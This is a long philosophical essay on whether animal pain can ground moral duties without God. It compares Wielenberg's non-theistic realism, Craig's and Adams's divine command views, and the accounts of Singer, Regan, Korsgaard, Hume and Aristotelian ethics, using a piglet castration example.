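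Rawlette says that pain feels like something that anyone who can help ought to stop, and that this feeling doesn't specify who has to act. Both claims are open to Carlson's objection. Her argument from personal identity depends less on these claims. A patient who asks for an anaesthetic at next month's appointment is acting for the sake of someone who will share most of his memories and plans. On the theory Rawlette finds most plausible, there is no self beyond such connections that both makes the request and has the treatment. If next month's pain still gives the patient a reason to act today, she sees no ground for denying that other people's pain gives him one too.

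Many people will reply that shared memories and plans are enough to make the future pain his special concern. But if her argument works, it also works for animals, because nothing in it depends on the sufferer being human. Rachels (1998) defends the same conclusion, that each of us has as much basic reason to promote others' pleasure and spare them unpleasant experiences as to do so for ourselves.

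### Can the badness of pain be a basic fact?

Someone who agrees with Moore that badness is not a natural quality need not turn to God to explain it. Erik Wielenberg argues in *In Defense of Non-Natural, Non-Theistic Moral Realism* (2009) that some moral facts are true in every possible world and that no further fact explains them. He calls them *basic ethical facts*, and one of his examples is that pain is intrinsically bad. Many theists likewise believe that God exists necessarily and without further explanation. Wielenberg thinks that asking what the badness of pain rests on makes no more sense than asking, on their view, what God rests on.

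To see what troubles his critics, suppose that two boys kick two dogs, and that the two cases are exactly alike, including the boys' motives. If one boy does wrong, so does the other. Most philosophers who believe in moral facts accept that these facts *supervene* on non-moral facts, which means that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. But it is not obvious why this should be so.

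We say that hurting an animal for fun is wrong *because* it is cruel. J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher who denied that there are objective values, asked "just what in the world is signified by this 'because'?" He found the connection mysterious since, in his view, an act's cruelty does not logically entail that it is wrong, yet the two do more than just happen to occur together.

Wielenberg answers that the "because" in "the act is wrong because it is cruel" signifies necessity, since causing pain just for fun is wrong in every possible world. This can't be the whole answer. Seven is prime in every possible world where a boy kicks a dog for fun, but his kicking the dog doesn't make seven prime. The cruelty has to *make* the act wrong, and the appeal to necessity doesn't explain how it does. Wielenberg has a better point when he says that Mackie just assumed there are no substantial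 necessary truths. A theist who believes that God exists necessarily can't assume that.

Nagel thought that the badness of pain is just the fact that there is a reason to want it to stop, not the mysterious extra property Mackie was looking for. In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel gives the example that if something he does will make another creature suffer, that counts against doing it. When the two discussed this, Mackie objected that we don't need such reasons to explain anything that happens, and so have no cause to believe in them. Nagel replied that claims about reasons are not meant to explain what happens. It would still be true that a man with his hand on a stove ought to take it off, even if a physiologist could explain his every movement without mentioning that.

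Craig's complaint is close to Mackie's, although Craig believes in objective values. In a passage Gel quotes, Craig asks why anyone should think that "strange, nonnatural moral properties" exist if atheism is true, let alone that they are attached to natural events. He and J. P. Moreland, another Christian philosopher, say they understand what it is for a person to be just, but are bewildered by the idea that justice itself exists even if there are no people. They think that without God, values are left "floating in an unintelligible way".

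Wielenberg replies that he believes only in facts about justice, such as the fact that it is just to give people what they deserve. That fact could be true before there were any people, and it makes a person just when he acts accordingly. Pain is a simpler case. If pain is necessarily bad, then before there were animals it was already true that if anything ever felt pain, its pain would be bad, even if no badness existed yet.

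### Do theistic accounts explain more?

Craig and Moreland often rely on the work of Robert Adams, who identifies the Good with God. He is describing what goodness is, not what the word "good" means, just as people who knew the word "water" still had to discover that water is H2O. On his view, other things are good because they resemble God in the right way. A merciful character is therefore good in every possible world, because God is merciful in every possible world. This explains why mercy is necessarily good, which Wielenberg leaves unexplained.

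But Wielenberg argues that Adams's theory also ends in unexplained moral facts. It doesn't explain why the Good exists, or why the Good is loving and merciful. God's existence can't explain the Good's existence, because the theory says that God and the Good are the same thing, as water and H2O are.

Craig's own account also has a stopping point. When he considers why God's nature should be the standard of goodness, he says that everyone except a nihilist has to recognise some ultimate standard, and that God is "the least arbitrary stopping point". He adds that God is by definition worthy of worship. Wielenberg points out that if a being is worthy of worship, that is itself a moral fact, and Craig does not explain it.

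The Internet Infidels essay illustrates the difficulty with Asura, an imaginary all-powerful creator who is hateful and cruel by nature. If a creator's nature can be the standard of goodness, why would cruelty not be good in Asura's universe? A follower of Adams can answer that we already know roughly what goodness is like, as people knew what water was like before chemistry, and that Asura does not fit. This is a fair answer, but it means we can recognise goodness before we know that it is God.

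The best reply for a theist is to admit that explanations have to stop somewhere and to argue that his own stop at a better place. Wielenberg's basic facts, such as that pain is bad and that it is just to give people what they deserve, form a list with nothing to connect them. Adams traces the goodness of mercy, justice and love to a single being, and a theory that explains many things by one is usually better than a list. Once we know that water is H2O, we do not go on to ask what ties the two together, but on Wielenberg's view pain and badness are two very different things that always go together, and this does seem to call for an explanation. William Wainwright, another theist, adds that God's existence may explain itself, in the sense that anyone who fully grasped God's nature would see why God exists. Wielenberg finds this idea at least as mysterious as the facts it is supposed to help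 explain.

The theist's greater economy is a real advantage, but Rawlette can claim much the same advantage without God. She identifies badness with a feeling, so she has no link between badness and the feeling to explain. The theistic theory is also less helpful about pain than about mercy. If things are good because they resemble God, then a dog's agony might be bad because it makes the dog resemble God less than a healthy dog does. But a stone presumably resembles God less than either dog, and being a stone isn't bad. A theist might say instead that the dog's pain is bad because a loving God wants it to stop. But God presumably wants it to stop because of how it feels to the dog, and in that case how it feels already counts against it.

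Wielenberg thinks the badness of pain needs explaining less than the existence of a perfect person who created the universe does. Theists will probably think the opposite. But Craig cannot deny that pain would be bad in a godless world just because nobody can say what its badness rests on, since his own account also contains moral facts that nobody can find a basis for.

### Craig's guinea pigs

Craig can accept part of what Mark's dentist example shows. Gel points to Craig's reply to the philosopher Mark Murphy about *prudential value*, which is what makes a life go well or badly for the one living it. Craig was "inclined to agree" that this value is independent of God. Even on naturalism, he said, we could sensibly speak of what makes human beings well off or what helps an animal species to flourish. So he can accept that, in a world without God, a toothache would be bad for an atheist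 and a broken leg would be bad for a dog.

He denies that moral value follows. He says we could give an objective account of what is good for guinea pigs without thinking that their flourishing is morally good or that anyone is obliged to promote it. Without God, he thinks, treating human flourishing differently would be speciesism, an unjustified bias in favour of our own species.

This is convincing as a point about flourishing in general. There are objective facts about what makes a tapeworm thrive, but they give nobody a reason to want it to thrive. Nagel and Rawlette, however, begin from what pain is like, and a tapeworm can fail to thrive without feeling anything. It is much harder to believe that scalding a guinea pig is bad for the guinea pig but doesn't otherwise matter. The charge of speciesism wouldn't embarrass Rawlette either, because she thinks it is indefensible to discount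 an animal's experience merely because the animal is not human, and that a very happy pig may have a better life than a barely happy person.

To keep his first premise, Craig has to say that if there were no God, a universe where animals burned for a million years would be no worse than one where they lived in comfort, although it would be worse for the animals. He may well accept this, since he thinks that without God even the Holocaust would not have been objectively wrong. Anyone who finds the claim about animals incredible has a reason to reject the premise.

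His remark that nobody has an obligation to promote the flourishing of guinea pigs is harder to answer by appealing only to the badness of pain. In his burns ward example, Nagel argues that everyone has a reason to want the man in the next bed to get his painkiller, but he doesn't argue that everyone has a duty to bring it to him.

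## Why would people owe animals anything, if lions owe zebras nothing?

Everyone may have a reason to want a zebra's pain to stop, but only someone who can act for moral reasons can have a duty to spare it. Lions can't. In 2011 Craig tried to show from this that neither the zebra's pain nor any right of the zebra's can explain why a person should leave it alone. Set out in steps, his argument is:

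1. A lion that tears a zebra limb from limb does no wrong.
2. The zebra's pain is the same if a man does it.
3. So the pain cannot be what makes the man's act wrong, or the lion's act would be wrong too.
4. A right of the zebra's cannot be what makes it wrong either. If the zebra had a right not to be harmed, why would that right "evaporate" when the attacker is a lion?
5. So if the man does wrong, it must be because he has a duty that lions lack.

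Craig is right that pain is not enough to make an act wrong. A falling rock can hurt a zebra as badly as a poacher can, but nobody does wrong when the rock falls. Pain can still be part of what makes an act wrong. Craig changes the attacker while keeping the victim the same, and finds that it matters who attacks. We can also change the victim instead. A man who tears up his own stuffed toy zebra does nothing wrong, though he is as much a moral agent as a man who tears up a live one. So the man's agency can't be the whole explanation either. Craig's wording is compatible with pain being part of the explanation, since he says only that the act cannot be wrong "simply because" the zebra would feel pain.

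His argument about rights would also show that tourists on safari have no right to life. Lions sometimes kill people, and the lion does no wrong then either, though the victim may suffer just as much as if a man had killed him. The better conclusion is that a right is a claim against somebody, and that nobody has claims against lions. If Tom has borrowed £20 from Anna, she has a right to get it back from Tom. She still has that right when a passer-by gives her nothing, and the passer-by hasn't violated it.

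The American philosopher Tom Regan, who wrote the best-known defence of animal rights, put this in terms of moral agents and moral patients. In an extract from his 1983 book, printed with *Introduction to Part One*, he points out that a small child can do no wrong, but that a man who beats her certainly does. Toddlers bite each other, and nobody infers that adults may bite toddlers. A zebra could be in the same position as the child, unable to have duties but able to be wronged. (Whether people should protect zebras from lions is a separate question, and *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals* (2012) finds a weakness in Regan's theory there.)

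### Do only moral agents have rights?

Craig could repair his argument by denying that a zebra can have rights at all. The American philosopher Carl Cohen had already argued this in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986), a defence of animal experiments. Cohen asked whether a lion has a right to eat a baby zebra, and whether the baby zebra has a right not to be eaten, and he thought neither question makes sense. In his view, rights are claims that members of a community of moral agents can make against one another, and animals can neither make such claims nor respond to them.

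Babies can't make moral judgements either. Cohen replied that a person can have rights without having this ability. In his view, babies and people with severe brain damage have rights because they belong to a kind of being that makes moral judgements, and animals don't belong to such a kind.

Regan raised several objections to this reply, but Nobis (2016), in *Tom Regan on ‘Kind’ Arguments Against Animal Rights and For Human Rights*, thinks some of them fail. Regan accused Cohen of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member, as if every part of a one-ton car weighed a ton. But Cohen can say that a baby belongs to a kind that reasons morally without saying that the baby reasons morally, just as a man who has lost his legs still belongs to a two-legged kind. Regan also imagined that a genetic accident made E.T. and a few friends the only moral agents in their species. He argued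 that they would surely have rights, so belonging to a species of moral agents can't be necessary for having rights. Nobis answers for Cohen that E.T. still belongs to a relevant kind, "moral agent".

That answer deals with the example, but if kinds need not be species, every individual belongs to many kinds. A baby and a pig both belong to the kind of being that can suffer, and Cohen needs to explain why that kind doesn't count. Belonging to a kind also doesn't usually give an individual the entitlements of its more capable members. Six-year-olds, for example, may not drive, even though they belong to a kind that drives cars.

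Even if Cohen is right that animals have no rights, his view does little to support Craig's, because he denies that all duties come from rights. Cohen says his dog has no right to exercise or veterinary care, but that he has an obligation to provide both. He also calls it uncontroversial that animals "surely ought not to be made to suffer needlessly". So an animal's suffering could give people a duty even if animals have no rights.

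Craig, Cohen, Regan and Mark agree that duties exist only where there are agents who can understand and follow them, and that among the animals we know, only humans are such agents. Mark wrote in *Animal pain and a basis for their ethical treatment on atheism* that, as far as we know, a lion's killing of its prey has no moral dimension. This identifies who has duties, but it doesn't explain how a pig's pain could give a person one. Philosophers have offered several explanations that do not mention God.

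### Singer and equal consideration

In 1789 the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote of animals that the question is not whether they can reason or talk, "but, Can they suffer?" Peter Singer built his case for animals on the same thought. He argues that anything that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. When we think morally, we may not give an interest extra weight because it is our own or belongs to someone of our race or sex, and Singer sees no better reason to favor the interests of our own species. He concludes that a pig's pain counts as much as an equally bad human pain. In his view, our duty is to do whatever best satisfies the interests of everyone affected, counted equally.

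Anderson's *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life* (2005) presents this principle as a demand on moral agents, which is why it places no duties on lions. It allows us to treat pigs and people differently, since a pig has no interest in learning to read, but it forbids us to discount the pig's pain on the grounds that it is a pig's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, the campaigner Richard Ryder coined the word *speciesism* for this kind of bias in the 1970s, and Singer popularized it.

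Cohen readily called himself a speciesist, and he thought the comparison with racism atrocious. He argued that races do not differ in any way that matters morally but species do, because only human beings reflect on right and wrong and govern themselves accordingly. This difference does matter for some purposes. For example, a doctor has to ask a patient's permission to operate because the patient can give or refuse it. But the ability to reflect on right and wrong has no obvious bearing on how much a burn matters to whoever is burned, and Cohen doesn't explain why a rat's burn should count for less when it hurts just as much.

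A more serious difficulty is that Singer's method allows too much. Regan (2009), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, an essay first printed in 1985, describes a rich and disagreeable Aunt Bea, who wants to go on living. Her nephew could have her killed without anyone finding out, inherit her money and give a large part of it to a children's hospital. If the happiness of the children and their families outweighs what she loses, a utilitarian has to say that having her killed is the nephew's duty. Regan thinks this goes wrong because utilitarians treat individuals like cups, giving value only to the sweet or bitter liquid inside and none to the cup itself.

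Utilitarians often reply that people would live in fear if such killings were allowed. But a secret killing would frighten nobody, and other people's fear is not the main thing wrong with killing Aunt Bea. A bolder reply is that our horror is a good guide in ordinary life, where killing relatives for their money does no good, but an unreliable one in a story designed to make it beneficial. Many people will find this hard to accept. Even if that reply fails, the story counts only against the idea that we should always produce the best total. Someone could agree with Regan that we may not kill Aunt Bea and still agree with Singer that a pig's pain counts as much as the same pain in a person. That claim about equal pain is the part of Singer's view that matters for whether awareness of pain can give us duties.

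### Regan and the value of the individual

Regan was at least as determined as Singer to stop people from hurting animals, but he thought the fundamental wrong was treating them as resources that exist for our use. He wrote that it "isn't the pain", though pain makes the wrong worse, often much worse.

Regan's argument begins with people. If someone tortures a small child, he wrongs the child, and not just the parents or the public. The child cannot yet reason morally, so that ability can't be what protects her. Regan argues that she is protected because she is a *subject-of-a-life*, an individual who perceives, wants, remembers and anticipates things, and whose life can go well or badly for her. He says that all such individuals have equal *inherent value*, regardless of how useful, clever or happy they are. If this value came in degrees, a genius might have a stronger claim to respect than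 a slow child. Many animals are also subjects-of-a-life, so on Regan's view they have the same value and the same right to respectful treatment. Abbate (2016) explains in *How to Help when It Hurts* that this right gives moral agents a duty not to harm these individuals, although Regan allows exceptions.

In *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position*, Mary Anne Warren objected that inherent value is mysterious. Regan explains at length that it isn't pleasure, usefulness or merit, but says less about what it is. Memory and foresight also come in degrees, so it is odd that the value based on them is all or nothing.

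In a new preface to his 1983 book *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) answers that a theory without inherent value would be simpler but worse. He tests moral theories partly by how well they fit the beliefs people still hold after thinking calmly, impartially and with good information. One such belief is that we may not sacrifice one person just because others would gain, and he thinks we cannot make sense of it unless individuals themselves have value. He also answers the critic R. G. Frey, who denied that a woman with advanced dementia has a life as valuable as a normal adult's. Regan agrees that her life may contain less that is good, but he is talking about the value of the woman herself, not of her life.

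This is a respectable way to argue, since scientists also believe in things they can't see because they explain what scientists can see. But it works best for cases like Aunt Bea's, where someone proposes to use one individual for the benefit of others. The terrible pain it would cause seems enough to explain why we shouldn't burn a child, and we can give the same explanation for a pig without any theory of inherent value.

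Regan's emphasis on the individual draws attention to whom an act wrongs, which talk of good and bad outcomes can hide. Suppose your neighbour kicks your dog. On some views, he wrongs only you, by upsetting you and perhaps damaging your property, so he has a duty *regarding* the dog but no duty *to* it. Regan thinks this is plainly false, and that the dog is the main victim. Philosophers call a duty *directed* if we owe it to someone in particular, whom we wrong by breaking it.

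### Korsgaard's use of Kant

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant denied that we have duties to animals, because he thought that only rational beings are persons and everything else is a thing. In his view, a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work violates no duty to the dog, but he damages his own humanity, because people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. This makes the case against cruelty depend on a guess about psychology. If a man could set fire to cats and remain kind to his neighbours, Kant would have trouble explaining what was wrong.

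Christine Korsgaard thinks that Kant's own method leads to a better answer, which she develops in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). The main steps are these:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Other animals apparently cannot, which is why only people have duties.
2. When someone decides to have a toothache treated, he takes relief to be worth having. He expects others to respect this, and not to stop the dentist for fun.
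3. Relief is good for him because he is an animal that can suffer. His being rational has nothing to do with it.
4. So he is already treating the good of an animal as something that deserves respect.
5. Pigs are also animals for whom things can be good or bad. He can't consistently demand respect for his own animal good and deny it to theirs.

A follower of Kant might object to the move from the patient's toothache to the pig's. Perhaps the patient is asking others to respect his *choice* to be rid of the pain. Although the pain comes from his animal nature, his claim on others would then come from his being a person who makes choices and can respect theirs in return. The pig would have no such claim, because it has made no choice and will not respect anyone else's.

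Korsgaard can answer with the case of a patient who learns that during next week's operation he will be delirious, able to suffer but not to reason or choose. He will still insist that the surgeon keep him out of pain, so he cares about the suffering of a creature that, for those few hours, can't reason. The Kantian could reply that this creature counts only because it will later be a person again. But that sounds like an excuse for leaving pigs out, since the operation would be so horrible because of the pain, not because of the later recovery.

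It is less clear what the patient commits himself to when he sees the dentist. He may just want the pain gone, without thinking that others must care about it. Korsgaard thinks that nobody can act for reasons without taking his ends to be good in a way that others must recognise. If she is wrong, her argument doesn't apply to a complete egoist, though he also has no grounds to complain if somebody stops the dentist from treating him.

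### Hume, Mark and sympathy

The philosopher David Hume doubted that reasoning alone could make anyone care about another's pain. He thought we begin with sympathy. When we see someone suffer, we feel some of it ourselves, and we dislike the character of the person who caused it. We sympathise more with those near us, so we learn to correct for this by judging people from a general point of view, as if we had no personal connection to the case. For Hume, to call a man cruel is to say that people dislike his character when they judge from that point of view, and our duties to be kind depend on these shared responses.

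Hume wrote that the "laws of humanity" bind us to treat animals gently, but that justice doesn't restrain how we treat them, because they are too weak to make us feel the effects of their resentment. On his view, a man who starves his horse is cruel, but he doesn't violate any right of the horse's.

Mark's account is close to this, though he relies more on consistency. He knows of no good reason to withhold from animals the empathy that decent people show to one another. He rejects the argument that our greater strength justifies the difference, because the people who make it would not accept "might is right" as an excuse for what one person does to another.

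In his 1985 essay, Regan objects that, on a crude contract theory of morality, whales and baby seals would be safe because people love them, while laboratory rats might have no protection. Appeals to sympathy face the same objection, since they also make protection depend on what people happen to feel. People adore their dogs and eat pigs, which are not obviously less able to suffer. Hume's correction helps, because someone who judges from the general point of view has to set aside the fact that he has never met the pig. It also implies that a man who enjoys hurting cats is still cruel, because other people's responses set the standard, not his own.

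But suppose everyone came to enjoy hurting cats, and no amount of information or impartial thought would change this. A follower of Hume can still condemn that society, because we judge it by the feelings we have now. Its members could condemn our squeamishness in the same way, and he has no further standard to show that they are mistaken. Their cats would suffer as much as ours, so it is hard to believe that their feelings could determine whether hurting them is wrong.

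### Aristotle and the good human life

Gel avoids this problem in his answer to Craig by basing duties on human nature, which does not change with our opinions. He argues that all human beings by nature want to flourish, whatever else they want, and that some kinds of action are necessary for flourishing while others always damage it. "If you want to be healthy, eat vegetables" applies only to people who care about health. But nobody can stop wanting his own good, so an instruction that begins "If you want to flourish..." applies to everyone. Since murder is contrary to human flourishing, nobody ought to murder.

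To get a duty about animals, we have to add that cruelty to them damages a human life, or that treating them decently is part of a good one. When Gel discusses guinea pigs, he gives the animals themselves no part in the explanation, so this is another indirect account, like Kant's. Tormenting guinea pigs, if it is wrong, is wrong because of what it does to the tormentor's life. Most people would say that this is backwards, and that tormenting guinea pigs makes someone a worse human being because of what it does to the guinea pigs.

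Two other philosophers in this tradition may have a better answer. Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that we judge human character much as we judge the roots of an oak, by what members of the species need to live well. People need to trust one another, so keeping promises is part of being a good human being. But a good person keeps a promise because he made it, not for the sake of his own flourishing. The same could be true of compassion. People need it because they live with children, the sick and the old, but a compassionate person helps an injured dog because the dog is in pain.

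Rosalind Hursthouse describes a change in her own outlook in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. She came to see her enjoyment of meat as greedy and self-indulgent, and to see animals as having "lives of their own, which they should be left to enjoy". She changed her view of what a decent person would notice about animals and care about, without deciding that animals had rights.

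This is an improvement, because it puts the dog's pain back into the reason for helping the dog. But human needs still explain why compassion is a virtue, and Gel considers a case that shows why this matters. Mark Linville, a critic of naturalism, imagined wolves that had evolved reason and regarded obedience to the alpha as the highest virtue. If what is good depends on the nature of the species, rational wolves might flourish without compassion for their prey, and they would then do no wrong by tormenting a deer. Gel is prepared to accept that different rational species could have different duties, though the deer would suffer just as much whatever the wolves' duties were.

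He also suggests a way out, which is that perhaps any rational creature, whatever it evolved from, has an interest in responding properly to the value it can detect by reason in the things around it. Gel uses this idea to explain why all rational beings should respect one another's dignity. But they might also detect by reason that a deer's pain is bad. In that case rational wolves would have to spare the deer as well, and for the right reason. The badness of the pain would then be the main reason to spare the deer, and flourishing would only explain why it is good for a wolf to care. Accepting this would move a philosopher a long way from Aristotle and towards Nagel.

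### Castrating a piglet

Pig farmers often castrate male piglets in the first days of life, because meat from uncastrated males can have an unpleasant smell. Mark lists castration without anaesthetic among the practices that would be hard to oppose if animals felt nothing. Suppose that an anaesthetic would cost fifty cents, and that a farmer does without it to save the money. Each account can condemn him, but for different reasons:

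| Account | What the farmer does wrong | Whom he wrongs |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | He lets fifty cents outweigh severe pain | The piglet, in that he discounts its interest, though he violates no right |
| Regan | He hurts the piglet and treats it as a resource | The piglet |
| Korsgaard | He denies the piglet's good the respect he demands for his own | The piglet |
| Hume and Mark | He is callous, as a sympathetic and impartial person would see | The piglet suffers, but for Hume it has no claim of justice |
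| Gel | He acts in a way that is bad for a human being, if callousness is | Nobody, or perhaps himself |

Singer's verdict depends on whether the benefits outweigh the pain. If the farmer saved fifty cents on each of a million piglets and used the money to prevent far more suffering elsewhere, Singer would have to consider approving. In practice, the money goes towards profit or cheaper bacon, and it is hard to believe that either matters as much as the pain.

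Regan would not be satisfied if the farmer paid for the anaesthetic, since the pig would still be on its way to the butcher. He compares such reforms to giving a veal calf "a little straw" and some companions. But his theory does not fit this case neatly, because he avoids disputes over borderline cases by applying it to mentally normal mammals of a year or more, and the piglet is a few days old. He adds that other animals may also be subjects-of-a-life, and that being one is only a sufficient condition for inherent value, so he can give the piglet the benefit of the doubt. Still, the capacity to feel pain is a more secure basis for a duty to a newborn animal than anything else on Regan's list, because we can know that cutting the piglet without an anaesthetic is a serious matter without knowing whether it remembers yesterday or anticipates tomorrow.

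Gel's account has the most trouble. The farmer may be a gentle and generous man who castrates piglets quickly, as his father did, and doesn't think about it again. To condemn him, Gel has to find some harm to the farmer's own life, and there may be none, or none comparable to the harm to the piglet.

### Which of these duties are objective?

Regan's theory is meant to pass Craig's test for objective duties, which must hold whatever human beings believe. According to Rowlands (2009), in *Animal Rights*, Regan thinks an animal has inherent value whether or not anyone values it. However, Regan also thinks that we can be justified in accepting a moral theory but can never know that it is the true one.

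For much of his career Singer did not believe in objective moral truths, but he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek now argue that anyone who thinks clearly can see that one individual's good matters no more than another's. On this later view, the farmer's duty is objective in Craig's sense. Singer held the principle of equal consideration in both periods, so people can accept what he says about pigs while disagreeing about whether moral truths are objective.

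The duties Korsgaard describes meet Craig's test as worded, since the farmer cannot escape them by disbelieving in them. But she thinks that values come from how rational agents must think when they act, and that we don't discover them already existing. A realist such as Wielenberg wants values to be more independent of our thinking than that.

Hume and Mark base their standard on what people feel and care about, so it does not provide objective duties in Craig's sense. If there are objective duties, as Craig believes, neither Hume nor Mark has explained them, even if they explain well why most people would wince at what the farmer does.

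Gel set out to show that objective morality does not need God, so it is surprising that he admits duties may not be objective "in the technical sense" of Craig's argument. He admits this because, on his account, a duty binds us only because we want to flourish. He thinks this matters little, since nobody can help wanting to flourish, and a person who denies that he has a duty is still mistaken. This is a fair reply to the charge that his duties are matters of opinion. It is less helpful for justifying duties to the piglet, because it is strange for the piglet's protection to depend on what the farmer most deeply wants for himself.

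## Does a duty need someone who commands it?

The farmer could admit that the piglet's pain is bad and that he has a good reason to spend the fifty cents, and still ask why he *has to*. People have good reasons to do many things they have no duty to do, such as learning first aid or ringing an old friend this week. Someone who doesn't do these things has usually done nothing wrong.

In 2011, Craig asked about people who hurt other animals, "Who or what prohibits them from so doing?" A prohibition seems to need someone to issue it, and a bad thing such as pain can't do that. So even if Nagel is right that everyone has a reason to want the piglet's pain to stop, Craig can reply that this doesn't show that anyone has forbidden the farmer to cause it.

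### What sets a duty apart

In *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, Adams (1987) distinguishes breaking an obligation from failing to do what one had most reason to do. A person may laugh off the second kind of failure, and nobody need mind. But if he breaks an obligation he is guilty, and laughing it off would normally be offensive.

The American philosopher C. Stephen Evans, who also defends divine command theory, has a longer list of the features of duties. Cuneo's *God and Moral Obligation*, a review of Evans's 2013 book of the same name, gives four. We can be mistaken about our duties. Duties give us reasons that settle what to do and leave us open to blame if we ignore them. Something about duties explains why we should care about them. They also bind us as persons, whatever group we belong to.

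A duty of this kind would apply to the farmer even if he cared nothing for pigs, and he would have to answer for breaking it. Nagel's argument may account for the first part, since a reason that applies to everyone applies to the farmer too. It is less clear whom he would have to answer to, since the piglet will never ask him to explain himself.

### From duty to a lawgiver

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that the modern idea of moral duty makes sense only with a lawgiver. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she called this idea a survival from an earlier conception of ethics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory*, she argued that "ought" sounds like a verdict, which suggests a judge. Christianity taught people to think of ethics as God's law, and many who stopped believing in God kept talking as if that law still applied.

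Anscombe proposed giving up the idea of moral duty, which she said "ought to be jettisoned if this is psychologically possible", and talking about virtues instead. On her view, an atheist could still call the farmer callous, but shouldn't add that he has broken a moral law.

The history may be right without proving that duty still needs a lawgiver. The word "disaster" once referred to unlucky stars, but people who reject astrology still have disasters. The philosopher Alan Donagan added that if God's laws express God's reason, and human reason is good enough to guide our lives, then people could work out what the moral law requires without mentioning God. Njoroge (2018) also points out that Anscombe's challenge succeeds only if both duty needs a lawgiver and human beings cannot fill that role themselves.

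Evans takes from Anscombe the idea that duty has a special character that any good theory must explain. He thinks God's commands explain it. He finds it surprising that we have duties to all other people, including strangers who can neither help nor harm us, and says this "cries out for an explanation". Cuneo replies that Evans already accepts that some goods and evils give everyone moral reasons, with or without a command. If reasons can apply to everyone without God, it is hard to see why it should be so surprising that duties do too.

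Adams gives a more detailed argument, which starts from ordinary relationships. If you offend a friend and he is angry with you, your guilt ends when he forgives you. If he doesn't forgive you, but you learn that the quarrel has done him good, you feel better but still somewhat guilty. Adams infers that guilt consists largely in being at odds with someone who required something of you. He therefore thinks obligations are a kind of social requirement, which exists only if somebody actually makes the demand. This would also explain why a duty feels like something we *have* to do, since we value our relationships with the people who make demands on us.

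But people often make bad demands and may fail to make good ones. Few societies, for example, have required people to do much for pigs. Adams therefore includes our relationship with God among those that can create duties. If the demands come from a God who loves all creatures, the farmer's duty does not depend on what his neighbours think of castration.

Adams's account of guilt fits wrongs done to friends better than wrongs done to animals. A man who kicks his dog in a temper may find it wagging its tail at him ten minutes later. He and the dog are no longer at odds, but he can and should still feel guilty. Adams could say that the man remains at odds with God, or with people who would be angry if they knew. Adams also allows that harm makes guilt greater. But the man's guilt seems to be about what he did to the dog, even though the dog required nothing of him.

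### Who requires us to obey God?

In a debate with the atheist philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Craig said that God's commands, "issuing from the Good, become moral duties for us". Wielenberg noticed that this relies on the further principle that you have a duty to do whatever the Good commands. The farmer can therefore put Craig's question back to him and ask who or what requires people to obey God.

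Plenty of commands create no duty. Cuneo's daughter, at the age of two, ordered him to stop talking to his wife, and he had no obligation to stop. Presumably God's commands are different because God has authority. That answer leads to a problem that the English philosopher Ralph Cudworth raised in the seventeenth century:

1. God commands people not to hurt animals needlessly.
2. This command creates a duty only if God has a right to our obedience.
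3. If God has that right, we have a duty to obey him.
4. According to divine command theory, every duty comes from a command. So the duty to obey God must come from another command, such as "Obey my commands."
5. But that command, too, creates a duty only if God has a right to our obedience, so it needs yet another command behind it.
6. Either the series never ends, or there is at least one duty that no command creates.

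One of Evans's replies is that the duty to obey God is only hypothetical, because it takes effect when God issues a command. Cuneo answers that many real duties are conditional too. For example, the duty not to murder means that if an act is murder, we must not do it.

Evans also suggests, as Adams does, that we ought to obey God in some sense that falls short of a moral duty. According to Moral Apologetics' *Chapter 4, Part II, of C. Stephen Evans’ God and Moral Obligations*, Evans adds that God can turn this weaker "ought" into a duty by commanding us to keep his commands. Cuneo objects that a person who defies a rightful authority wrongs that authority, which already looks like a moral failing. As a last resort, Evans says that most duties could still come from God's commands even if one does not. But the theory was about what a duty *is*, and the concession would weaken Craig's argument.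 If we can owe God obedience without a command, Craig needs another reason to deny that we can have a duty to a piglet not to hurt it.

A better answer relies on a distinction between two theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002). On the first, we have a single basic duty to obey God, and all other duties follow from it. On the second, being a duty just *is* being something God commands, as being water is being H2O. *The Prior Obligations Objection to Theological Stateism* (Choo 2019) recommends the second to defenders of divine command theory. On this theory, God's commands don't need an extra duty to make them duties, so step 3 is false unless it only repeats that God's commands are duties.

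This stops the regress, but the theist still has to say why duty is the same thing as God's commands and not the commands of a king or a two-year-old. Fear of punishment can't explain this, since, as *Groundless Morals* observes, it gives us a self-interested reason and not a moral one. Adams answers that we have more reason to obey a demand if it is good in itself and comes from someone good, within a good relationship. These principles are sensible, but Wielenberg points out that they are moral principles and that Adams does not derive them from God's commands. Adams can accept this, because his theory is only about duties. But then a command binds us partly because of reasons that existed before it, and we may wonder why such reasons could never be enough for a duty on their own.

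### What would a command add?

Wielenberg (2022) argues in *Divine Commands Are Unnecessary for Moral Obligation* that an obligation can sometimes exist without a divine command. He imagines that he has solemnly promised his wife to stop staying out late drinking, because it has damaged a marriage he values. One evening he is at the bar and has not yet broken the promise. His companions are moving on to hard liquor, and he can foresee a good chance that he will take part in a murder if he stays.

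Wielenberg then uses only reasons that Adams accepts. Adams says that without God's commands murder would not be wrong but would still be "bad, and specifically horrible". Keeping the promise will have good results and expresses how much Wielenberg values his marriage, so he has powerful reasons to go home and hardly any to stay. The case also has the other marks of duty. He should take the promise seriously. If he breaks it, he is to blame, his conscience should trouble him, and his wife, who had a right to expect better, may reproach him. If God now commands him to go home, he has more reasons to go, but the reasons he already had were decisive.

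Wielenberg is not assuming that we have a duty to do whatever we have most moral reason to do. Adams gives a good counterexample to that idea: the moral reasons may weigh slightly against walking on a lawn, but nobody who does so need feel guilty. In the bar example, there is good reason to feel guilty, and only a demand is missing. Wielenberg thinks Adams never shows that a duty must include a demand. In ordinary life, duties often don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a husband who leaves his wife to empty the dishwasher and says she never told him to help.

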